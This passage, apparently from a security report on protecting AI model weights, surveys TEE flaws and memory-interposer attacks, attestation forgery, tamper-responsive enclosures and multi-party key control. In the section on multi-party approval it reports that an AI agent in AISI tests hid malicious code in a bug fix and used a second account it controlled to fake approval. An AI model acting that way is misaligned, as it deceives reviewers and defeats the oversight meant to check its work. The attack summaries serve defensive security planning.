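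The largest model in the three papers' detection tests has 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran one request at a time, although changes in the number of simultaneous requests are the most common cause of honest disagreement. A small experiment by Rinberg and colleagues suggests that this matters. They sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and mapped where the answers diverged. About 5% of the points had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine.

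Owners could remove most of this noise with software that always adds numbers in the same order. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this takes about 60% more computing, and it works only if the server and the checker use the same hardware. An honest server's output would then match the replay exactly, and even an attacker who knew the seed could not use near-ties to hide data.

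## Do hardware protections move the flaws into firmware and silicon?

An owner who puts weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) no longer has to trust the operating system, but must trust the chip, including its firmware, its microcode (the processor's internal instructions, which the manufacturer can update), its circuit design and the keys the manufacturer uses to sign updates. Critics object that this only moves the flaws to places that few people can inspect and that owners can't easily repair. Supporters reply that far less code has to be trusted, and that many of the known attacks require physical access to the machine.

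How serious the objection is depends on the access an attacker needs. Attacks that work through software alone are the most serious for an owner who plans for full software compromise, because that plan assumes the attacker already has that access.

### Attacks through software alone

Intel's current TEE for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine from the host computer. Google has reviewed TDX twice with Intel's help. The first review, summarised in Google Project Zero's *Technical report into Intel TDX* (2023), found 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in code that Intel had not yet released. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) covers the second review, which examined features Intel had added since, including one for moving a running virtual machine to another server. It found five more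 vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, and Intel confirms these findings in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

The worst of the five flaws let a malicious host obtain everything in a virtual machine's memory, unencrypted. CRN's *Intel*, a trade-press report on the review, quotes the researchers as saying this could happen after the machine had completed attestation. The weights could therefore have been stolen even if a key service had checked the server correctly before releasing the key to them. Intel has patched all five flaws. The worst one involved the new migration feature, so an owner could probably have avoided it by refusing keys to virtual machines that allow migration.

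More flaws have followed. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list eight notices about Intel's and AMD's protections between February 2024 and August 2026, four of them in 2026. The August 2026 notice covers TDX flaws that could let someone with control of the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. A February 2025 notice covers a flaw in AMD's microcode updates. The signature check was weak, so an attacker could load unapproved microcode without stealing AMD's signing key.

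Updates can fix most of these flaws, but not one in code built permanently into the chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on "Milan", the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had given each firmware version its own attestation key, so that a thief who broke into old firmware couldn't impersonate a newer version. The chip repeatedly applies a one-way function to a secret number, the root seed, and older versions get a number that has gone through more rounds. Someone who holds an old version's number can apply the function again to get the numbers for even older versions, but can't reverse it to get a newer version's number.

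Shen and Qin extracted the root seed itself, using only software. With it, they could forge a valid attestation for any firmware version, including versions that fix every known flaw. Their attack began with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 in Milan's permanent boot code. AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack depended on that earlier flaw. That is little help to anyone still using Milan, because AMD can't rewrite the boot code. But an owner can refuse to release keys to Milan processors, and Shen and Qin did not show that the attack works on later generations.

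A host can also learn secrets by watching how a protected program uses shared parts of the processor. In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responded to university and Google researchers who inferred sensitive data this way. It said programs inside the TEE can prevent the leak by following its guidance, which leaves the work to whoever writes the serving software. Weights are probably harder to steal this way than keys or prompts, because the main calculations read every weight in the same order whatever its value. Still, a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

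### A small board between processor and memory

In September and October 2025, two research teams published three attacks that require brief access to the inside of a server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, describes the first attack, WireTap. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed another attack, Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the WireTap team then extended its work to newer memory.

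| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained | Accelerator attestation | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key for forging attestations, in under 45 minutes | No effect reported | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Data from protected memory | No effect reported | Intel: out of scope |
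| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine, and signing keys from a protected program on AMD | Passed NVIDIA's check without any protection | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

These attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from such attacks, current processors turn the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text until the key changes, so someone watching the memory can see when a value repeats, even if they can't read it. Intel's older TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write.

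Intel gave up that protection to encrypt more memory. Chuang and colleagues report that the change raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

TEE.fail takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Anyone planning for full software compromise must assume the attacker already has that control, so the remaining defence is to keep strangers and some employees from getting three minutes of physical access to the servers. KU Leuven gives data centre maintenance staff as an example of people who could carry out Battering RAM, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

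Chuang and colleagues got around the protection on NVIDIA's accelerators without breaking into one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party checks two statements together, one from the Intel processor and one from the accelerator. Chuang's team forged the Intel statement and reused a genuine accelerator statement from a different computer. The check passed, while the work ran on a machine with no protection. An accelerator's memory sits in the same package as the chip and has no slot for an interposer, so the weak point was the main processor, whose statement the check also relied on.

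### One stolen key can imitate many machines

A key service identifies a protected server only by its signed attestation. Anyone who extracts one processor's attestation key can therefore sign attestations on any number of ordinary computers, and each will look like a genuine, protected server.

Suppose a company rents 10,000 servers, and its key service accepts any fully updated Intel processor. A thief with physical access to a server of their own can extract a key from it, then use that key to remotely request the key that decrypts the weights, without going near the company's servers. The thief also needs the encrypted file and a connection to the key service, but an attacker who controls the company's ordinary software has both.

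This weakens the argument that many attacks need physical access to the hardware, because a thief can carry them out on their own premises. Encryption may even increase the risk if it persuades the owner to be less strict about where copies of the encrypted file go.

The owner can close this route by keeping a list of individual processors it knows to be in secure places and accepting only those. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or checks on a server's location, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting them. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation add its own endorsement to the chip maker's signature. A thief would then have to extract the key from one of the listed machines. The owner must also trust the people who maintain the list and the computer that holds it.

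However, a list of processors does not protect against an attack like Shen and Qin's, because an attacker can steal the key from a listed processor inside the company's own building without anyone going in.

### Why chip makers leave out physical attacks

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the products' security guarantees. AMD plans no fix. The makers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators control physical access to the machines. Protecting a processor against anyone who can open the case is also much more expensive than protecting it against hostile software.

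The exclusion is reasonable for a company that owns the building, since it can hire guards and search visitors. But one of the main reasons to buy confidential computing is to avoid trusting the operator of a rented server, and under this exclusion the customer still has to trust the operator's guards and technicians. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, said in Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), "We don't know where the hardware is." The same article describes the physical protections at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as extremely robust, but leaves open whether a government could compel those companies to attack their own TEEs.

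At an SL5 site, the owner has to fill the gap left by the exclusion, because Thiergart and colleagues want the hardware to protect the weights even when someone physically attacks it.

Laboratory attacks are even harder to prevent with contracts or guards, because the attacker can spend as long as necessary on a bought or stolen chip. Shen and Qin describe 2021 work in which researchers extracted attestation secrets from three generations of AMD processors by disturbing the chip's power supply at precise moments. The cost of laboratory attacks can also fall quickly. Chuang and colleagues cite a 2020 estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment to tap a server's memory. Five years later, they did it for less than $1,000 with secondhand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

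### Flaws in management controllers and accelerators

Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely switch the machine on, view its screen and replace its firmware. It keeps running when the server is off, and security staff often give it little attention.

HD Moore's *Lights Out*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, reported on an AI-assisted search for flaws in these controllers. His project collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, and language models helped unpack, translate and analyse them, using 38 billion tokens between 1 July and 2 August. The project produced 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Moore tested promising leads in simulated controllers and on real hardware, and most of the initial leads were wrong. Writing exploits used only 6% of the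 tokens, while half went on measuring how many machines were exposed.

Moore also gave the same piece of Hewlett Packard Enterprise firmware to eight models and tracked 12 issues in it. All eight models found six of the issues, but two others each appeared in only one model's results. A defender who checks firmware with a single model may therefore miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

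A flaw in a management controller shouldn't expose weights inside a sound TEE, because the TEE is designed to protect them even if the whole host is hostile. The flaw can still help an attacker reach the layer beneath the TEE. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who can rewrite the firmware stored on the server's motherboard, and name the management controller as one way to do it. Some controllers can also directly read the host's memory on servers without a TEE, and those could include a server that runs the key service or checks the model's answers.

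Moore's main results also cover NVIDIA's BlueField 3, a network card with its own processor. A card of this kind could enforce an egress limit.

Much less is public about flaws in the accelerators themselves. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* produced security findings that were reported to NVIDIA, but the only open-source part of the system was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. The paper offers informed guesses about how the parts that experiments couldn't reach work. Few flaws in accelerator firmware have been published, which may mean that the firmware is sound or that few outsiders have been able to examine it.

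### What AI has found below the operating system

Google's second TDX review also used AI. Intel lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM among the tools, along with manual review and custom software, so it is hard to say how many of the five flaws the reviewers would have missed without AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind the models of late 2026.

Closed code gives less protection than it once did. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview can analyse closed-source software and build working exploits for it. For 33 of its 40 vendors, Moore's project extracted a complete file system from firmware using standard tools and no keys. The project could not read the code in older Huawei controllers offline, because the decryption key stays inside a secure chip.

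There is less evidence that AI can find flaws in the silicon. In mid-2026, *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, from the chip technology supplier Arteris, observed that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced a new leak through a processor's internal behaviour, or any published flaw in the firmware that starts a computer. Moore's later results fill part of the firmware gap, though they concern management controllers, which run a different kind of firmware. The lack of new processor leaks may reflect how hard such flaws are to find, or only that the early users of these models were searching ordinary software.

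### Is the smaller trusted base worth having?

The best argument for hardware protection is that it leaves little enough trusted code for people to examine. The second TDX assessment took five authors about six months, with Intel's help. No team of that size could review a whole operating system in that time. The assessment found five serious flaws, which is bad news about the code it covered but also shows that this kind of review can find and remove such flaws.

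The argument that this code rarely changes is weaker. Intel has kept adding features to TDX, and the worst flaw found in the second review involved one of them. Owners would benefit from a version with fewer features, even if cloud companies want more.

Future processors could also restore encryption that changes with every write, and add checks that detect when someone has altered or replayed memory. These protections reduce performance, which is partly why Intel discontinued the older version. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for such a fix unrealistic as of 2026. An owner may get protection sooner from the design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, because a thief would then gain much less by tapping the main processor's memory.

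Patching is a more serious problem. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that companies often have to test a fix and take systems offline to install it. Mythos produced working exploits for Windows flaws at about $2,000 each. Large operators can move faster. In seven of its eight notices, Google reported that it had already fixed its servers, though it may get earlier warnings than a company that runs its own data centre. Smaller or less careful operators may take years. Moore notes that manufacturers kept shipping controllers with a known flaw for years after it became public in January 2019.

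A key service can refuse keys to any machine with outdated firmware, so that slow patching leads to downtime instead of theft. This works only if the chip maker promptly marks the firmware as outdated. In 2022, according to Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable Intel machines still counted as trusted months after the flaws became public.

The small number of suppliers is the hardest problem to fix. An owner can put encryptors from two makers in series on a link between sites, but can't do the same with processors, because any chip that does the calculation has to hold readable weights. Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base where feasible, along with inspection, counterfeit detection and screening of the developers. These measures may catch a part swapped during delivery, but they are much less likely to reveal a backdoor in the approved design. They don't help if someone steals the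 maker's signing key or a government forces the maker to use it.

On balance, hardware protection is still better for any owner who would otherwise have to trust the whole host. An attacker who controls the host can read unprotected weights immediately, but needs another flaw, a stolen key or someone in the building to read protected ones.

### Which attackers each version stops

The table compares increasingly strict ways of using the hardware. Nobody has publicly tested these complete arrangements, so the verdicts are inferences from the attacks above. They also assume that the approved serving program has no exploitable flaw.

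| Version of the protection | Whom it should stop | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Any genuine chip, with old firmware allowed | Someone who steals a disk, or an administrator without specialist skills | Anyone who can use a published firmware flaw |
| Any genuine chip with current firmware | Also attackers who rely on published and patched flaws | Someone who extracts a key from their own server and can reach the key service |
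| Only listed chips with current firmware, in a guarded building | Also attackers who can tamper only with their own machines | A technician with a few minutes at a server, or anyone with an unpublished firmware flaw |
| The same, with the key released only to the accelerator | Also a technician who taps the main processor's memory | Anyone with a flaw in the accelerator's firmware, or the skill to attack the accelerator physically |

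In RAND's terms, the first two versions are useful against amateurs and some professional criminals (OC1 and OC2). The third should stop most crime syndicates working from outside but not an insider with access to the machines, though RAND puts both in OC3. The fourth makes that insider's work much harder and might stop some standard state operations (OC4). None of the four is reliable against an OC5 attacker, who has years to find an unpublished flaw and may be able to gain access to the factory or the signing key.

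These boundaries will move if AI makes firmware flaws easier to find. The third and fourth versions work against remote attackers mainly because few people know of an unpublished flaw in the right chip. Moore's project found 123 flaws in neighbouring firmware in about a month, so an owner planning for 2028 shouldn't assume that knowledge of such flaws will remain limited to states.

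## Can hardware and buildings reveal or resist tampering?

Intel and AMD leave it to whoever guards the building to prevent physical attacks on their processors. But the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes inside a server, while guards at an SL5 site may take five minutes to answer an alarm. An owner who worries about technicians therefore needs equipment that reacts to an intrusion by itself, or at least shows afterwards that one happened.

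*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several meanings of "tamper-proof". Tamper evidence is a lasting trace that an honest inspector can find later. Tamper resistance makes breaking in slow and expensive, as a safe does. Tamper detection uses sensors to catch an intrusion as it happens, so that the equipment can respond, usually by erasing keys.

The simplest tamper-evident device is a numbered seal across a lid. A thief may be able to replace it with a copy, so a better seal has a pattern that is very hard to reproduce, such as glitter scattered randomly in varnish. The owner photographs the pattern and compares the seal with the photograph at each inspection.

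A physically unclonable function (PUF) applies the same idea to electronics. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests embedding a mesh of fine wires in the wall of an enclosure. Each mesh has unique electrical properties, which a circuit can measure and use to produce a key. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the key. A PUF needs no battery, but producing the key can take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

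### How a key-storage module protects itself

A key-storage module can be as small as a card that plugs into a server. In a well-protected one, such as IBM's 4767, a mesh surrounds the circuit. The mesh's tracks are so close together that a drill should cut one or connect two. A monitoring circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance.

Other sensors detect attacks that bypass the mesh. Light inside the sealed case suggests that someone has opened it. Temperature sensors detect sudden cooling, because chilled memory keeps its contents longer after losing power, which gives a thief time to read it. Voltage sensors detect brief dips, which can make a processor skip a security check. If any reading leaves its normal range, the module erases its keys.

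The monitoring has to keep working when a thief unplugs the card, so its circuit usually has a battery, as Immler, Obermaier and colleagues explain. Staat and colleagues add that the system must treat a loss of power as an intrusion, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

The US standard for such modules, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The table lists the main physical requirements at the top two, based on AMD's *Physical Security* and summaries by the security testing firm atsec (2019, 2024).

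| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the module must detect intrusion | Covers and doors | The entire enclosure |
| Response | Immediately erase all unprotected keys and similar secrets | The same |
| Abnormal temperature or voltage | Built-in protection or a passed test | Built-in protection |
| Deliberately caused faults | No specific protection | Built-in protection |
| Tamper-evident seals | Each one individually identifiable | The same |

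A module can meet level 3 with just an alarm on the lid, so the case has to be strong enough to stop someone who drills through the side. Staat and colleagues cite a module in Amazon's key service that has level 3 physical security, a hard metal case and an internal tamper switch. The IBM card has level 4. The encryptors between SL5 sites need only level 3, although the attackers Thiergart and colleagues expect at those sites are the most likely to drill through a case.

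### How well certified modules have held up

Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, and found no public break of any. This is only limited evidence that the devices are secure, because makers keep their designs secret and few outsiders can study them. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate what each one would cost to open.

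In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM module, the 4758, without opening its case. They exploited a flaw in the commands that its banking software accepted. Staat and colleagues cite a separate analysis that found the 4758's physical security good. The Cambridge result matters more to an owner planning for full software compromise, because the attacker would already control the server that sends the commands.

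### From a card to a rack of accelerators

A key-storage card gives off little heat, so its maker can seal it completely. An accelerator such as NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to get through the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to let heat out of a sealed enclosure. A very thin mesh could sit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well. With air cooling, the air could pass through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. The closed loop leaves the fewest holes, but its pump is one more part that can fail inside the enclosure.

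Someone could also tap the cables where they leave the enclosure. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, the owner has to encrypt the very fast links between accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take computing equal to about 3% of an H100 accelerator's capacity, unless dedicated hardware did the work. If several accelerators share an enclosure, those links stay inside, and encrypting the slower connection to the wider network would take only about 0.5%.

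A larger enclosure is also quicker to design, because it doesn't have to fit closely around one maker's chip. But something inside it will soon break. Suppose 5% of accelerators fail each year, independently of one another.

| Enclosure around | Accelerators | Chance that none fails in a year | Accelerators lost in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 95% | 0.2 |
| One server | 8 | 66% | 1.8 |
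| One rack | 72 | 2.5% | 16 |

The true figures would be worse, because power supplies, cables and pumps fail too. An owner could install spare accelerators so that the rack never has to be opened to replace failed ones. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in the grids Google uses for its own chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. But at the failure rate in the table, more than a fifth of the rack's accelerators would have failed after five years.

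When technicians have to open the enclosure, the owner needs a way to tell a repair from an attack. A software command that switches off the sensors for maintenance would be dangerous, because an attacker who controlled the management computers could send it while an accomplice waited beside the rack.

Letting every opening trigger the alarm is safer. The server then loses its keys and its copy of the weights, so the technician repairs a machine that holds neither. Afterwards, trusted staff inspect the server, close it and reset the sensors, and the key service checks the server's attestation before releasing the key again. Each repair causes hours of downtime, and someone who hides a device during a repair can still defeat the enclosure if the inspection misses the device.

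### Sealed accelerators, from proposal to test

The most detailed public designs come from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which the British research funding agency ARIA commissioned. This work aims to let AI developers prove how they have used their chips, for example under an international treaty. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each accelerator, its memory and a small supervising processor inside a tamper-responsive enclosure. An intrusion would trigger the erasure of all secrets inside and could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the accelerator.

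The circuit that detects tampering would be separate from the supervising processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise, an attacker who had compromised all the software could set off the tamper response and destroy a whole data centre.

Nobody appears to have publicly tested a complete flexHEG enclosure of this kind. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power use. davidad, a researcher who helped develop the idea, said in a talk that its component problems were "still not all completely solved". The start-up TamperSec also develops enclosures for AI hardware. In the company's job advert on LessWrong, jonathan h claimed that its product prevents even nanometre-sized changes to AI chips.

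Staat and colleagues tested a tamper detector that uses antennas inside a metal case to measure how radio waves travel between them. Opening the case or inserting an object changes the signal. To attack it, they had a robot push needles through hundreds of small holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. In a ten-day test in a running server, where fans and temperature changes disturb the signal, it reliably detected a needle 1 mm thick pushed in 40 mm.

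This is good evidence that a sensor can monitor a whole server without a mesh around it. Staff can also reset the system after a repair, which they cannot do with a broken mesh. But the test used an old air-cooled server with two ordinary processors, and the signal may be too weak in some parts of a complicated case for the system to detect an intruder.

The original test also assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) argue that a determined attacker could copy or simulate the case and then transmit a false signal to hide the needle. They therefore added a panel of 64 tiny reflectors that the system can switch unpredictably.

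The panel also helps with a regulatory problem. The first system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which could interfere with other users. When Shaygan Tabar and colleagues cut the bandwidth to 20 MHz in a desktop computer, the share of needles the system missed rose from zero to 77%. Changing the panel's settings at random lowered the share to between 36% and 70%. They report that choosing the settings carefully improves detection further.

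Other researchers have tried to destroy the chip itself. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, reports eight trials with small explosives on an older NVIDIA accelerator. Four clearly destroyed the chip. In the others, the chip stayed intact, came loose or suffered no clear damage. The speaker considered the method reliable when the explosives were properly positioned, but acknowledged it would need permits, trained staff and approval for transport. Few data centre operators would want explosives in a room where technicians replace parts every day.

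### False alarms

A sensor that can detect a thin needle may also react to an ageing fan, and measurements in a quiet laboratory don't show how often this would happen. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the largest disturbance they had seen without an attack, which rules out false alarms in the data they already had but not in later measurements. The server test also lasted only ten days, and a server that raised a false alarm once a month on average would have about a 72% chance of raising none in that time.

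In *Secure Computing with Zymbit's D35*, Geerling took apart a small sealed computer that is already on sale and noted that doing so in its "production" mode would have made it unusable. The computer can react to events such as an opened cover, a high or low temperature, or a weak battery. If the owner chose to erase the keys in all these cases, a broken air conditioner could cause them to be erased even if nobody had tampered with the computer.

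The harm a false alarm does depends on how the server responds. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, and each server raises one false alarm every ten years. The company then gets 1,250 false alarms a year, or three to four a day. If an alarm only erases the weights from the server, staff inspect the server and load them again. If an alarm destroys the server's eight accelerators, the company loses 10,000 accelerators a year, a tenth of the total.

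Erasing an accelerator's data is usually enough to stop theft. Permanently destroying the accelerator is more useful for a treaty, where the owner may be the one breaking the rules and would reload the data.

### Shielded racks, compute cores and memory

Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for unencrypted data to cover an accelerator's compute cores and memory as well as its root of trust. They let each owner choose the mechanism and say the response "may include" erasing sensitive data. A site could therefore meet this requirement as written with sensors that only raise an alarm, which would give a fast attacker several minutes before the guards arrived.

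Protecting the memory is harder than protecting a key because there is much more data to erase. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can move about 3 TB a second, so overwriting everything would take at least 27 milliseconds, and only works if the chip still carries out commands. Cutting the power also clears the memory, but not instantly, and it takes longer if the thief has chilled the memory.

The draft's 100-decibel shielded racks are meant to stop radio signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz from escaping, but they might also help detect tampering. Radio sensing needs a closed metal case, and the shielding would block false signals that an attacker transmits from outside. Nobody appears to have tried radio sensing in shielded racks, and moving coolant may make the measurements much noisier than in a desktop computer.

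Protection also has to begin before the equipment arrives. Thiergart and colleagues ask chip makers to use anti-tamper technology during design and manufacturing. They ask owners to inspect critical parts with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards. Nevo wants the US government to share more of its own anti-tamper technology, which it has sometimes withheld as too sensitive, and to run test centres where specialists attack AI hardware. These centres would address the largest gap in the evidence, which is that outsiders currently have to rely on manufacturers' descriptions.

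### When a broken seal comes too late

By the early 2000s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had tested more than 200 kinds of seals and reported getting past all of them, mostly within minutes and with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but argue that it would be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

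Inspecting a random sample of servers can help enforce a treaty, but it is poorly suited to catching theft. Suppose inspectors check a random 1% of 10,000 servers. If a government has secretly altered 100 of them, the inspectors have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. A thief may need to alter only one server that holds a complete copy of the weights, and the inspectors then have a 1% chance of finding it. Even with a perfect seal on every server, the owner would learn of the theft only at the next inspection, when the copy could already be abroad.

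Seals are much more useful when someone checks them before anything secret is at risk. A new accelerator holds no weights, so staff can reject one with a damaged seal and lose only the hardware. When an encrypted drive carries weights between enclaves, the sender can keep the key until the recipient has inspected the drive. If the seal is broken, a thief has at most an unreadable file, and the sender can erase the key.

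Erasing a key protects only the copies that the key encrypts. Unencrypted copies left over from training would make even a flawless enclosure pointless, just as they can defeat confidential inference. The owner has to remove them before paying for enclosures, and check for new ones whenever engineers make a backup or move a model to another machine.

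## Can approval by several people survive compromised computers?

Someone has to be able to release a key, add a program to the key service's approved list or unlock an encrypted drive. If one person can do any of these alone, a thief only has to bribe or impersonate that person. Security staff therefore often require several people to approve such actions, which they call multi-party control.

The SL5 draft includes two options for approval by several people. One is an approval rule, which anyone who controls the access system can bypass. The other is a key split among several holders, none of whom can use it alone, so an attacker can't bypass it by switching off a rule.

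An approval rule also counts accounts, and one attacker may control several of them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes tests in which AISI gave AI agents internet access and removed their usual safeguards. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix. It then used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. Two employee accounts at an AI company would be harder for an outsider to get, but an attacker who controls the staff's computers already has them.

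### Splitting a key between three people

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. The example below splits a key between Alice, Bob and Carol so that any two of them can recover it. It uses a clock with 11 numbers, where 0 follows 10. The key is 7, and the computer picks a random step, here 3.

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 + 3 | 10 |
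| Bob | 7 + 3 + 3 = 13 | 2 |
| Carol | 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16 | 5 |

Suppose Alice and Bob meet. Counting from Alice's 10 to Bob's 2 takes three moves on the clock (0, 1, 2), so the step must be 3. Going back 3 from Alice's 10 gives the key, 7.

Alice cannot work out anything about the key from her share alone. For example, the key could be 0 with a step of 10, or 1 with a step of 9. Each of the 11 possible keys fits her share with exactly one step, and all the steps were equally likely. A faster computer or a better AI system doesn't help, because her share doesn't contain the missing information.

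In symbols, holder number x gets 7 + 3x on the clock. To require three holders, the computer adds a second random number multiplied by x². Real systems use a clock with more than 2²⁵⁶ numbers so that a 256-bit key fits.

The whole key still exists on the computer that splits it and on the one that puts it back together. If either runs compromised software, the attacker can copy the key the next time the company creates or uses one.

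### Signing without assembling the key

A key-storage module can keep the whole key inside its case and use it only when enough people insert their smart cards. The approvers still need to know what they are approving. If the cards unlock the module for a whole session, an attacker who controls the server can send extra requests before the session ends.

Threshold signing produces a signature without ever assembling the key. Suppose the message is the number 4 and its signature is the key times the message, 7 × 4 = 28, which is 6 on the clock. The key equals twice Alice's share minus Bob's. Alice, whose share is 10, computes 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 on the clock. Bob, whose share is 2, computes −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3. Adding their results gives the signature, 6, although neither has seen the other's share.

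This toy version is insecure because anyone could divide the signature by 4 to get the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists anywhere.

| Arrangement | Where the whole key exists | What an attacker who controls ordinary software still needs |
|---|---|---|
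| Approval rule on a server | On the server, or in a service that obeys it | Nothing |
| Split key, reassembled on a server | On the server, each time someone uses it | Patience |
| Module that requires several cards | Inside the module | A flaw in the module, or approvers who can be deceived |
| Threshold signing | Nowhere, if the holders create it jointly | Enough holders who can be deceived, or flaws in enough of their devices |

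Threshold signing can protect the order to release the weights, but not the key that decrypts them. A chip that has to decrypt a terabyte quickly needs the whole decryption key. A company could have several people jointly sign the order and make the key service check their signature, but the service and the receiving chip would still handle the complete key.

### Two-party control at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) argued that every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models should have two-party control. Nobody would have permanent access to the critical systems. Employees would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason.

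Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's system for controlling access to weights. An employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. Anthropic says this makes the compromise of any one user account less likely to expose the weights. That claim is reasonable for one account, but an attacker who has compromised all the software controls every account. The public description fits an approval rule better than a split key, although Anthropic may have left out details for security.

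Anthropic doesn't claim that the two-party system stops its own trusted staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its security standard, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes everyone entitled to request access through the two-party system.

Two-party approval was still among the ten controls in the August 2026 report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether this control has important exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

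### Custodians and the two-person rule

For operations on weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the approvers to be a custodian, someone vetted to the highest of five levels and screened again every 13 months. They see dual authorisation partly as a way to make up for weaker background checks, because a private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The NIST text they build on suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation helps only if the company has enough custodians that a briber can't predict who will be on duty.

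The two-person rule applies the same idea to rooms. Two custodians must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone not cleared for the zone, including a supplier's technician, needs a constant escort who logs the visitor's actions. This makes a three-minute attack on a server's memory much harder to hide, provided the escort can recognise one. An escort who has never seen the inside of a server may mistake an interposer for an ordinary part.

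### How the internet signs its root zone

The root zone, the top of the internet's address book, lists who runs endings such as .com and .org. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, protects it with a signing key stored in modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Since 2010, people have met about four times a year to use the key.

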